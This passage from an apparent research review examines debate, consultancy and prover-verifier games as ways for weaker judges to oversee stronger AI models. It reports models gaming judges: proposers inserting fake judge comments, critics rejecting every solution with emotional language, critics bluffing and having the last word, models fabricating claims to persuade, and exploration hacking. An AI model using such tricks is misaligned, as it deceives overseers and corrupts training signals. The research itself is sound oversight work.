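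That loss of accuracy is small, but changing the instructions could cause a much larger one. The most persuasive instruction was to give many facts and pieces of evidence. With it, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other instructions. Conversations that combined the most persuasive settings had about 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had about six, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

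Inaccuracy did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more claims were more persuasive, but for a given number of claims, having more inaccurate ones made no difference. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence that falsehood is a by-product of persuasion. If nobody checks the claims, rewarding a model for making more of them gives it no incentive to make them accurate.

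In debates about stories, verified quotes and an opponent discourage unsupported claims, but nothing similar checks what the model says in a political conversation.

Later studies give little reason to expect people to resist a lone persuader. Study 1 of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people and with elite debaters, including four world champions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models trying to persuade people made false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading but technically true ones in 37%. Human persuaders made false statements about as often. Across AI and human persuaders, only 1.4% of conversations contained a misleading statement without a false one, so a judge who could check facts would have had a false statement to catch in nearly every conversation that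 contained a misleading one.

*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model to persuade people about harmless topics can make it more likely to persuade them on harmful ones without being asked. Debate training could have the same effect, since it also rewards persuasion.

### Letting the consultant choose its answer

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. Unlike the consultant, though, the chatbot isn't told to defend a wrong answer half the time. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argues that researchers should compare debate with a consultant that chooses its own answer and learns to make the judge as confident as possible in it. After training, the user takes the answer the consultant chooses.

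Suppose that, for a given question, the best argument the consultant can make for the right answer leaves the judge with confidence $c_R$, and the best one for the wrong answer leaves it with $c_W$. A consultant that knows these numbers and wants the highest reward gives the right answer whenever

$$c_R > c_W$$

This holds even if the consultant would prefer to deceive, because deceiving the judge would earn it less reward. A judge can be far too trusting and still train the consultant well, as long as it accepts right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. The invented judge from earlier accepts 98% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones, so it is right only 58% of the time with assigned sides. If the same gap holds on every question, a fully trained open consultant will still always choose the right answer.

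Roger notes that Khan and colleagues' consultants were more convincing when right, even after strong selection. He gave a 70% probability that open consultancy trained with reinforcement learning would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY. One reason is that training averages out random errors in the judge's verdicts, whereas the verdict on a single debate includes them. Another is that a consultant free to choose an answer can work through the problem first, while one with an assigned side may find that its reasoning leads to the other answer.

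One researcher from the earlier experiments replied that debate could have the same advantages if debaters also chose their answers during training. The researcher defended the even split as a way to measure how much useful information a judge gets from each protocol, since the judge can't score well just by trusting the model.

Akbir Khan, who led the experiments with persuasive debaters, objected that $c_R$ may not exceed $c_W$ without an opponent. He said that he could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational and also that it is irrational, and a judge who heard only one of these arguments might accept it. In debate, the judge compares the two. When the wrong answer to a question is more convincing, open consultancy is worse than ordinary consultancy, because a trained consultant will choose the wrong answer every time.

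Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable models, but said it is an empirical question when the difference begins to matter. The even-split baseline shows how much a judge learns from the arguments, so it is fair for comparing protocols as sources of information. A developer deciding whether a second debater is worth adding needs to compare debate with open consultancy, because a model used without a second debater would choose its own answers.

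### What happens when the model chooses wrongly

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, where an opponent challenges the model's chosen answer. They did not train any models. They reused debates and consultancies with assigned sides, keeping the consultancies where the assigned side matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. The model's own answer was right on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions where the judge saw everything, and 71% of questions with images.

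Judges followed the model's wrong answers much more often in open consultancy than in open debate. They did slightly worse in debate when the model was right, because the opponent sometimes talked them out of a correct answer. On the questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well under both protocols, and weaker judges did worse in debate.

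The judge's overall accuracy is higher with consultancy here partly because the model was usually right. If the model is right 88% of the time, a drop of one percentage point in the judge's accuracy on right answers cancels a gain of about seven points on wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important for training that the judge notices mistakes, since a judge who accepts wrong answers reinforces them.

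These results don't directly test Roger's condition, which compares the best arguments for both answers to the same question. Questions that a model gets wrong tend to be harder, so judges may do worse on them whatever the consultant does. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is why judges did worse against consultants defending their own wrong answers than against those assigned wrong answers. The consultants also weren't trained to persuade the judge, so the experiment can't show which answers such training would teach them to choose.

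*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* later used open consultancy as its main baseline. Letting the proposer defend its solution made judges accept the solution more often, whether or not it was right. Adding a critic reduced judges' acceptance of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models, without making them reject many more right ones. It made no difference in the other two pairs. Debate therefore keeps its advantage over a fairer baseline in some cases, but the advantage is less consistent than the comparison with assigned consultants suggests.

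### Training the judge against the persuader

A single persuader might mislead the judge less if the judge learned from its own mistakes. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on grade-school maths problems. A prover model writes a solution, and a much smaller verifier model scores how likely it is to be correct. As in consultancy, the verifier sees only one solution at a time.

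The prover receives one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and in the sneaky role, an incorrect one that does. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

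A solution that is less convincing than average loses a point even if it fits the role. Training worked less well with an alternative reward that put fitting the role first. The researchers suspect that the two roles settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

After each round, a new verifier learns from a mixture of right and wrong solutions, including those from earlier provers. The prover then restarts from its original state and trains against the new verifier. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions, and the helpful prover solved more problems. People given 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, although they took no part in the training.

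A prover trained only on correctness solved more problems than one trained with this method, but its solutions became so hard to follow that people judged them less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in problem-solving a "legibility tax". The method also seems to need a suitable difference in size between the prover and the verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training compute, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

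In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The prover could choose any answer, as in open consultancy. In early rounds, it eventually learned to convince the verifier with wrong solutions. The researchers stopped each round when fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, then trained the next verifier on solutions from throughout the round. In later rounds, the prover generally took longer to reach this point, and against some of the larger verifiers it never did within 8,000 training steps. A small pilot study found no significant improvement in how accurately people judged the solutions, but its design was flawed.

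### When a lone persuader can help

The early rounds of this experiment show how demanding Roger's condition is. A verifier may usually score right solutions higher than wrong ones when training begins, but the prover keeps producing new solutions during training, and it only has to find one kind of wrong solution that scores higher than the right ones.

Training a single model to persuade can improve its answers if the model chooses which answer to argue for, can find the right one, and faces a judge who finds the right answer more convincing than any wrong one. Chandna and colleagues' corrected run seems to have come close to meeting these conditions, at least while it lasted. In the original story experiment, the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it.

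Even if training a model to persuade improves its answers, the judge's verdicts may not improve, because a reward for persuasion alone gives the model no reason to make its right answers easier to tell from its wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues addressed this by using known answers both to reward the prover and to train the verifier. A developer could do the same and hope that the improvement carries over to questions without known answers, but Kirchner and colleagues used only one kind of problem and did not test this.

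If the judge can't check anything the model says, arguments for right and wrong answers may be equally convincing, and more persuasion then makes the judge more confident but no more accurate. A judge that can check some claims is in a better position, but if it never learns, the model can keep exploiting its mistakes. The single-player runs in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* test one model against a judge that can check some claims but doesn't learn.

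## Reinforcement learning when one model proposes and another criticises

Two experiments from 2026 used reinforcement learning to train a proposer and a critic on competition maths problems. The proposer wrote its own solution, so no experimenter assigned it a wrong answer to defend. The critic got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, even if the solution was right. The judge was a weaker model that didn't learn during training, and the debate rewards didn't depend on the true answers. Success in these experiments meant that the proposer gave more correct answers, whereas Arnesen and colleagues hoped training would make their judge more accurate.

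A team at Google DeepMind writes in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that after training it would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic. The team accepts that the critic may lie, and compares it to a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest case available whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a critic that misleads the judge does harm only if it makes the proposer's answers worse.

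### Better answers and a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) used copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, as debaters and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the main judge. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. In the short version of the debate, the proposer writes a solution and the critic responds. In the long version, the proposer then writes a rebuttal and the critic replies to it, so the critic has the last word in both.

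For comparison, the researchers trained two proposers without a critic. One was rewarded when the judge accepted its solution (open consultancy), and the other when its answer matched the true one. They expected open consultancy to do worst, debate to do better, and training on true answers to do best. The results with the Llama judge followed this order. Proposer accuracy on new questions rose in all four runs, including open consultancy.

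Repeat runs with Qwen3-30B as the judge gave four results too close together to rank. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

The proposer improved, but after about 50 steps of training on the long debate, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it had begun to reject correct solutions. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, calling it incomplete or inadequate as a proof whether or not it contained an error. In long debates, the critic first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then declared it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge also rejected more and more correct solutions, but the change was slower and smaller.

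Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection, has no incentive to be honest, and speaks last. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would solve the problem or just lead the critic to a subtler trick.

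The gain over open consultancy is weak evidence for debate. It comes from one random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. They had also not yet tested an untrained critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also reports that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of these problems, which is probably why the researchers weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to solve problems it could already solve, but with fewer tokens.

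### Learning from a judge that is usually wrong

The proposer can improve under such a judge because training compares attempts at the same question. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates per question and subtracted the proposer's average reward on that question from each of its eight rewards. Training then reinforced solutions that scored above the average and discouraged those below it, however low the average was.

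Suppose that 80 of a proposer's 100 answers are right, and that a critic has made the judge so suspicious that it accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The judge correctly accepts 16 right answers and correctly rejects 19 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 35%, whereas accepting every answer would give 80%. Training still favours right answers, however, because their average reward is 0.20, compared with 0.05 for wrong answers and 0.17 overall.

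More generally, let $s$ be the share of the proposer's answers that are right, and let the judge accept right answers with probability $p$ and wrong ones with probability $q$. Relative to the average reward, the two kinds of answer earn

$$\text{right: } (1-s)(p-q), \qquad \text{wrong: } -s(p-q)$$

while the judge's accuracy is

$$sp + (1-s)(1-q)$$

The direction of training depends only on whether $p$ is greater than $q$. A lenient judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones has the same gap of 15 percentage points as the suspicious judge. On average, it gives the proposer the same push towards right answers, even though 80% of its verdicts are correct, compared with 35% for the suspicious judge. Roger's condition for open consultancy also requires only that the right answer be more convincing than the wrong one.

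Of the answers the suspicious judge accepts, 94% are right, compared with 83% for the lenient judge, but the suspicious judge rejects 64 of the 80 right answers.

If the judge becomes too suspicious, the proposer stops learning. The gap between $p$ and $q$ cannot be larger than $p$, so if a critic gets nearly every solution rejected, right answers earn hardly more than wrong ones. In the runs by Wells and colleagues, the judge apparently still favoured right answers enough for the proposer to keep learning. The runs lasted only about 100 steps, so they don't show whether this would have continued.

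### A score for the judge

The larger of the two experiments is the one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026. Its researchers score the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts track whether the answers are right:

$$\text{MCC} = (p-q)\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{m(1-m)}}$$

Here $s$, $p$ and $q$ have the same meaning as before, and $m = sp + (1-s)q$ is the share of all answers the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0, and a judge that is always wrong scores −1.

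The suspicious judge in the example accepts 17% of all answers and has an MCC of about 0.16. The lenient judge has an MCC of about 0.22, so the two are much closer on MCC than on accuracy. This suits an experiment about training, because the MCC is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $q$, which is also the condition for training to favour right answers.

However, the coefficient pools all the questions, while the proposer learns from differences between attempts at the same one. A judge could accept every attempt at an easy question and reject every attempt at a hard one. If half the questions are easy, and 90% of attempts at the easy ones and 30% at the hard ones are right, the judge's MCC is 0.61. The proposer would still learn nothing, because all its attempts at any given question earn the same reward. A stable MCC during training is therefore encouraging but doesn't guarantee that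 the proposer can still learn from the judge's rewards.

### Training without a critic

In the DeepMind experiment, one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them on its own. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

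For each solution, the researchers asked the judge for eight separate verdicts and rewarded the proposer with the share that favoured it. If six verdicts favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Both models could reason privately before writing anything the judge would see.

With no critic, the proposer's reward kept rising, but the judge's MCC fell steadily. Proposer accuracy rose at first and then declined. By then the proposer was learning to hack the judge instead of solving the problems.

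The proposer's most common trick was to write comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob, the critic, which was not used in these runs. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began to repeat the proposer's steps instead of checking them.

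One published example is a puzzle about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds new ones. There are nine letters, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive straight after lunch and be typed first, which gives 128 orders. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive when part of the pile is gone. After its calculation, the proposer added, "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted it.

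Tricks like this can work on almost any question, whereas a mathematical method helps with only some. The researchers saw signs of this when they trained on a fifth of the questions, which sped up both learning and judge hacking. In that setting, a proposer trained on true answers did much better on its training questions than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when the reward was the judge's verdict. The researchers conclude that fooling the judge generalizes more easily than mathematical skill does.

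*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found the same kind of failure in self-play, where models learned to write wrong answers that a judge without an answer key tended to accept. Making the judge commit to its own answer first cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. This is simpler than debate, but it depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. A judge that gets the answer wrong may reject a correct solution because it doesn't match its own.

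The DeepMind researchers also tried two remedies that needed no critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better. The proposer hacked this judge even faster, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to write short numbered steps, meant to be easier to check. Its accuracy reached a lower peak and then fell further, perhaps because the format interfered with the maths.

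### Adding a critic

When the proposer faced a critic whose critiques had a word limit, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Proposer accuracy rose more slowly but to a higher peak, and then stayed close to it:

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak proposer accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
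| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Training on true answers shows roughly how much the proposer could have gained from a judge that made no mistakes. Adding a critic recovered

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 45\%$$

of the difference between training on the judge alone and training on true answers.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* estimates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. The researchers acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent evidence. It also pools runs with different settings, and the figure for true answers comes from a single run. The two-point gain is probably real, but the 45% figure could change noticeably if the researchers repeated the experiment.

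They consider it more important that accuracy didn't fall after the peak. They could find each run's peak because they had an answer key. A developer without one would not know when to stop training, and training too long without a critic would make the answers worse.

Slower learning may explain part of the difference in stability. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. A proposer without a critic might also take longer to start hacking the judge if it learned that slowly. Running the baseline at the same rate would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

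Slow learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the debaters seem to have stopped improving. The researchers tested this by matching each saved proposer against slightly earlier and later critics, and each critic against different versions of the proposer. Later critics did better than earlier ones for roughly the first quarter of training, and later proposers did better for the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the two showed no clear sign of cycling through the same strategies.

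This check is less demanding than the one Buhl and colleagues proposed. Further training against a frozen proposer could reveal a winning strategy that neither player had found while both were learning.

### What the critic contributed

In one published debate, the critic does what Irving and colleagues had hoped. The problem asks for the smallest value of an expression, and the proposer reduces this to finding the smallest possible sum of three positive numbers that multiply to 1 and meet one further condition. The proposer shows that the sum cannot be below about 3.62, then assumes that it can equal this bound. In fewer than 100 words, the critic points out that it cannot. The judge checks this and finds that the sum could equal the bound only if all three numbers were equal. Since they multiply to 1, each would then be 1 and the sum would be 3. The judge rejects the solution without solving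 the problem. The proposer's answer was about 15.86, and the true minimum is $22\sqrt{11} - 57$, or about 15.97.

Some critiques were weaker. Late in training, the critic either pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped or complained about ambiguities in the wording, such as whether a number had to be real. These complaints occasionally won it a few of the eight verdicts but seldom a majority. In another published debate, the critic attacked a correct solution to a logarithm problem by claiming that it contradicted itself. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

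The critic's instructions had little effect on what it learned. The default prompt told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, while an alternative told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did so under either prompt, because it was rewarded only for rejections.

The judge's task was also harder than it needed to be. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. After a critic exposes a mistake, the judge may still have to work out the answer itself to see whether the mistake mattered. In Irving and colleagues' theory, the judge needs to check only one small step. The logarithm and minimum problems show that the judge could sometimes use a critique well, but the researchers say they don't fully understand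 why adding a critic kept the judge's performance stable.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

To make the judge more dependent on the debate, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge sooner. Adding a critic improved both the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy, and letting the proposer answer the critic improved them further. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched the level debate had reached under the normal judge. Preliminary tests with the normal judge had found no benefit from a rebuttal.

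The weakened judge's MCC was lower than the normal judge's from the start, but with a rebuttal it declined at about the same rate as the normal judge's did without one. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. The formula for the proposer's reward partly supports this, because even a small preference for right answers pushes training towards them. A smaller preference gives a weaker signal, so training takes longer.

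The debates themselves were worse. The critic relied mainly on bluffing, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer replied in bold type and capital letters, with accusations of its own. Even so, a rebuttal could help the judge recognise a bluff. In one published case, the critic told the judge to look carefully at a calculus step without saying what was wrong with it. The proposer explained why the step was standard, and the judge took four sentences to accept the solution.

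### Models told to give wrong answers

The researchers also tested whether training would overcome instructions to mislead the judge. They told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and make sure the final answer was wrong. Accuracy started much lower than usual, and the proposer sometimes revealed its instructions in the solution. But peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary instructions, both with and without a critic. As before, debate gave a higher peak and a more robust judge.

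For the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. The reward discouraged defending wrong solutions, since the critic lost when the judge accepted a solution, but it did not discourage attacking right ones. After training, the critic still invented errors, and the judge often believed it. The judge's MCC was lower than in ordinary debate, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as in ordinary debate.

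The researchers describe this as a mild test. A model instructed to give wrong answers may stop once the reward favours right ones. A model that misled people in pursuit of its own goals could resist training through exploration hacking, which means avoiding the answers that training would reinforce.

In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported trying to produce exploration hacking in debate. They first trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to argue for wrong answers to general knowledge questions. They then trained it through self-play debate, with instructions to keep answering health questions wrongly and to answer all others normally. About 14% of the training questions were about health. Unlike in the maths experiments, the critic gave its own answer, and both debaters could change their answers.

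Accuracy on topics other than health recovered most of the way to the original model's level. Accuracy on health questions recovered much more slowly, and longer debates slowed the recovery further. The choice of judge made little difference. The debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on other topics, and the judges usually penalized their attempts to answer wrongly, so the debaters weren't colluding.

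The main cause was that improvement on other topics had stopped carrying over to health. Training on other topics alone restored health accuracy almost completely when the researchers removed the instruction, but hardly helped with the instruction in place, and the model had to learn from the few health questions it saw. When half the training questions were about health, both groups recovered at the same slow rate. This is consistent with the DeepMind result that the reward eventually overrides a bad instruction, but here adding rounds of debate delayed the recovery.

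### Critics rewarded for the truth

In the main DeepMind runs, the critic stopped improving early. To test whether it could recognize wrong answers, the researchers trained critics on fixed solutions, with rewards based on the true answers. A critic rewarded for the accuracy of its own verdict learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the true verdict improved only slowly.

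The critic could therefore learn to recognize mistakes, but it struggled to learn how to convince the judge of them. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may rarely change them. They summarize *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* as finding that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at classifying solutions. Their own experiment suggests that this advantage may not be enough if the judge doesn't respond to the criticism.

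A judge can be easy to mislead even if it is hard to convince of the truth. In ordinary debate, the critic wins by pushing every verdict in the same direction, so one tactic can work on every question. A critic rewarded for the truth has to make the judge favour right solutions more and wrong ones less, and a more forceful tone cannot do both.

Brown and colleagues found that a critic can also unlearn bad habits more slowly when its judge is weak. They trained a small critic to accept false claims about health, then rewarded it for judging claims correctly. The simulated judges varied in how often they penalized it for accepting a false health claim. With a judge that always did, the critic went from detecting 8% of these false claims to about 74%, and it was still improving when training ended after 6,380 steps. A critic without the habit reached about 90%. The critic with the habit remained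 further behind when the judge was less reliable.

### Limiting the critic

The main DeepMind result depends on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then told the critic to write no more than 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer critiques. Training behaved similarly under all three limits, although with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

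The researchers think that a critic will probably hack the judge unless something restricts it. In Irving and colleagues' theory, the honest side should win even when the dishonest side is as capable as training can make it. In these runs, the proposer did well only after the researchers had weakened the critic. The stable result came from a game they had balanced by hand, so it doesn't show that honesty wins when both sides argue without restrictions.

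The 150-word limit may also let wrong solutions through, because a critic may not have room to explain a subtle error. This may matter little for contest problems, where one sentence can often identify the mistake, but it could matter much more for a research plan or a large program.

Setting the limit took some trial and error, which was easier because the researchers could measure accuracy. Without an answer key, a developer might see the critic winning nearly every debate and know that something was wrong, but a critic that won more often only because it found more real mistakes would look similar at first. To tell the difference, the developer would have to read the debates or test the same rules on problems with known answers.

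In their blog post, the DeepMind researchers point out that the critic has an advantage even without a preference for long arguments, because it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack. They see some value in this, since it forces the proposer to be overwhelmingly convincing. But they say that the critic's capital letters and demands for rejection don't inspire confidence.

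In both experiments the critic misled the judge, but Wells and colleagues' proposer kept improving, while DeepMind's proposer got worse when it faced an unrestricted critic. This could be because the judges differed in how much more often they accepted right answers than wrong ones. Wells and colleagues' judge rejected many right answers but probably still accepted them more often than wrong ones. If DeepMind's critic won almost every time, the proposer would have had almost no signal to learn from. DeepMind's proposer and critic also shared weights, so training the critic could have made the proposer worse. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and Wells and colleagues' proposer might also have got worse in a longer run.

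When the proposer and critic share weights, discarding a lying critic after training still leaves a model that has learned to write the critic's false arguments. The DeepMind experiment measured whether the proposer's answers were correct, so it didn't test whether practice at inventing errors makes a model less honest in other situations.

### Does the critic need training?

The DeepMind researchers report that preliminary debates with frozen critics did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Using best-of-N, Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic gave most of the benefit and that selecting stronger critiques added no measurable improvement.

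The two results conflict less than they seem to. With best-of-N, the proposer cannot learn from one question how to beat the critic on the next. In reinforcement learning, it faces the same frozen critic thousands of times and can discover which mistakes that critic overlooks or what makes it concede, so a critic that helps at first may be useless by the end of training. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimizing the critic might help once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one.

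The evidence from DeepMind is also limited. The paper mentions the frozen critics in only one sentence, which also covers preliminary debates that allowed draws, and gives no accuracy figures for them. The critics were also separate models accessed through an API, so they may have differed from the trained critic in other ways.

Training changes the critic in two ways that this comparison can't separate. The critic learns from its own wins and losses, and it gets better at maths because it shares weights with the proposer. Testing a critic that always used the proposer's latest weights, but had no training of its own, would show whether better maths is enough. If it did as well as the fully trained critic, developers could avoid rewarding a model for misleading the judge. Wells and colleagues planned to test a fixed critic next but had not done so when they reported their results.

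Training both players also doesn't ensure that both learn enough for the comparison to be informative. In prover-estimator debate, Guan and Hou updated their estimator every iteration but their prover only every fifth iteration. Training ran for at most 100 iterations, so the prover received at most 20 updates, which may help explain why their smallest prover barely changed.

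## How the result changes with task, judge and model strength

Most of the evidence that judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive comes from QuALITY, where the debaters can read a story and the judge cannot. Developers would need debate to work on other questions too, including ones where the judge sees everything the debaters see but reasons less well about it. Several experiments changed the task, the judge or the strength of the debaters to test whether the result holds.

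Most of these experiments only compare the judge's accuracy in debate with accuracy in consultancy or when the judge answers alone. Few test whether accuracy rises as debaters become more persuasive. A good result on one of these tests is little evidence of a good result on the other. For example, debate could beat consultancy by ten points with every debater, weak or strong, even if more persuasive debaters didn't make the judge more accurate.

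### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the widest comparison, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks and about five million calls to language models. In three of the tasks, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. These are QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which the text is an expert's explanation of the answer. Five more tasks have no text to consult. They cover school and college subjects, grade-school maths, formal logic, common misconceptions, and the GPQA questions without the explanation. The ninth task has questions about images, which the judge can see.

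Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultants. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open-weight model Gemma 7B.

Debate beat consultancy with assigned sides on all three kinds of task. The result for images is the least certain, because it comes from one task and the paper calls the difference significant in one place but not in another.

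Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is more demanding:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, hidden text | Debate compared with answering alone, no text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On tasks where a text was hidden from the judge, every judge was most accurate when it was allowed to read the text. Even Gemma 7B did better reading the text than judging a debate about it between two much stronger models. The debates conveyed some of the missing information but left out a good deal of it.

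Kenton and colleagues think that GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges on the tasks without a text, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro got little or no benefit from debate. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, not to judge debates.

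### A weaker trend

The comparisons above measure the level of judge accuracy. To test how accuracy changes with debater persuasiveness, Kenton and colleagues gave Elo ratings to five debaters: the four models above, plus Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4. Each debater wrote only an opening argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 matches. Their Elo formula divides the rating difference by 500, where Khan and colleagues divide by 400, so a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 61% instead of 64%.

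Stronger models earned higher ratings on the tasks with a hidden text, and the judge was more accurate when two copies of a stronger model debated each other. On the tasks without a hidden text, the ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy changed little.

Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. The paper's main text reports that this advantage grew with the debaters' ratings only on the hidden-text tasks. The appendix describes the effect on those tasks more tentatively, with debate getting "slightly easier for honest debaters as models increase their convincingness". On the tasks without a text, it reports "less of a clear trend". Kenton and colleagues conclude that Khan and colleagues' finding may not carry over robustly from QuALITY to other tasks.

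This result rests on little data. If the 512 matches were split equally among the nine tasks, the three hidden-text tasks had about 170 in total, or about 17 for each of the ten possible pairs of debaters. Four of the five debaters are Google models, like the judge. The fifth, GPT-3.5, got a lower rating than the researchers expected from its general ability, and they suspect the judge preferred arguments from its own family of models. With only five debaters, one inaccurate rating could change the slope noticeably. The researchers didn't rate consultants this way, so they tested only the debate half of the comparison with consultancy.

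A flat trend on questions without a hidden text is partly what one would expect from a judge that can answer many of them itself. Suppose the judge ignores the debaters on a share $k$ of the questions and is right on a share $b$ of those. On the rest it relies on the arguments and is right on a share $a$. Its accuracy is

$$kb + (1-k)a$$

Only $a$, the judge's accuracy when it doesn't ignore the debaters, depends on how good they are. If the judge ignores them in three-quarters of cases ($k = 0.75$), better debaters who increase $a$ from 60% to 76% raise its overall accuracy by only four points. The debaters' ratings bunch together for the same reason. When the judge ignores both debaters, each wins half the time once they have swapped sides, so at the same $k$, a debater that wins 80% of the other matches wins only 57.5% overall.

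If the judge already knows the answer to a question, the debater on the right side wins however badly they argue, which produces a large truth advantage without any help from the debate. This could explain why Kenton and colleagues found the truth particularly easy to defend on the tasks without a text. The truth advantage on QuALITY is better evidence about the arguments, since the judge does little better than guessing without the debate.

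The researchers also read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of those the judge erred because of its own logical mistake. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that information. In Khan and colleagues' QuALITY debates, human judges most often went wrong because the honest debater provided poor quotes, which a better debater could fix. A better debater helps less when the judge reads a correct refutation and still gets the logic wrong.

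The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. Six depended on an ambiguous question, which the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer. More skilful debaters might do this more often.

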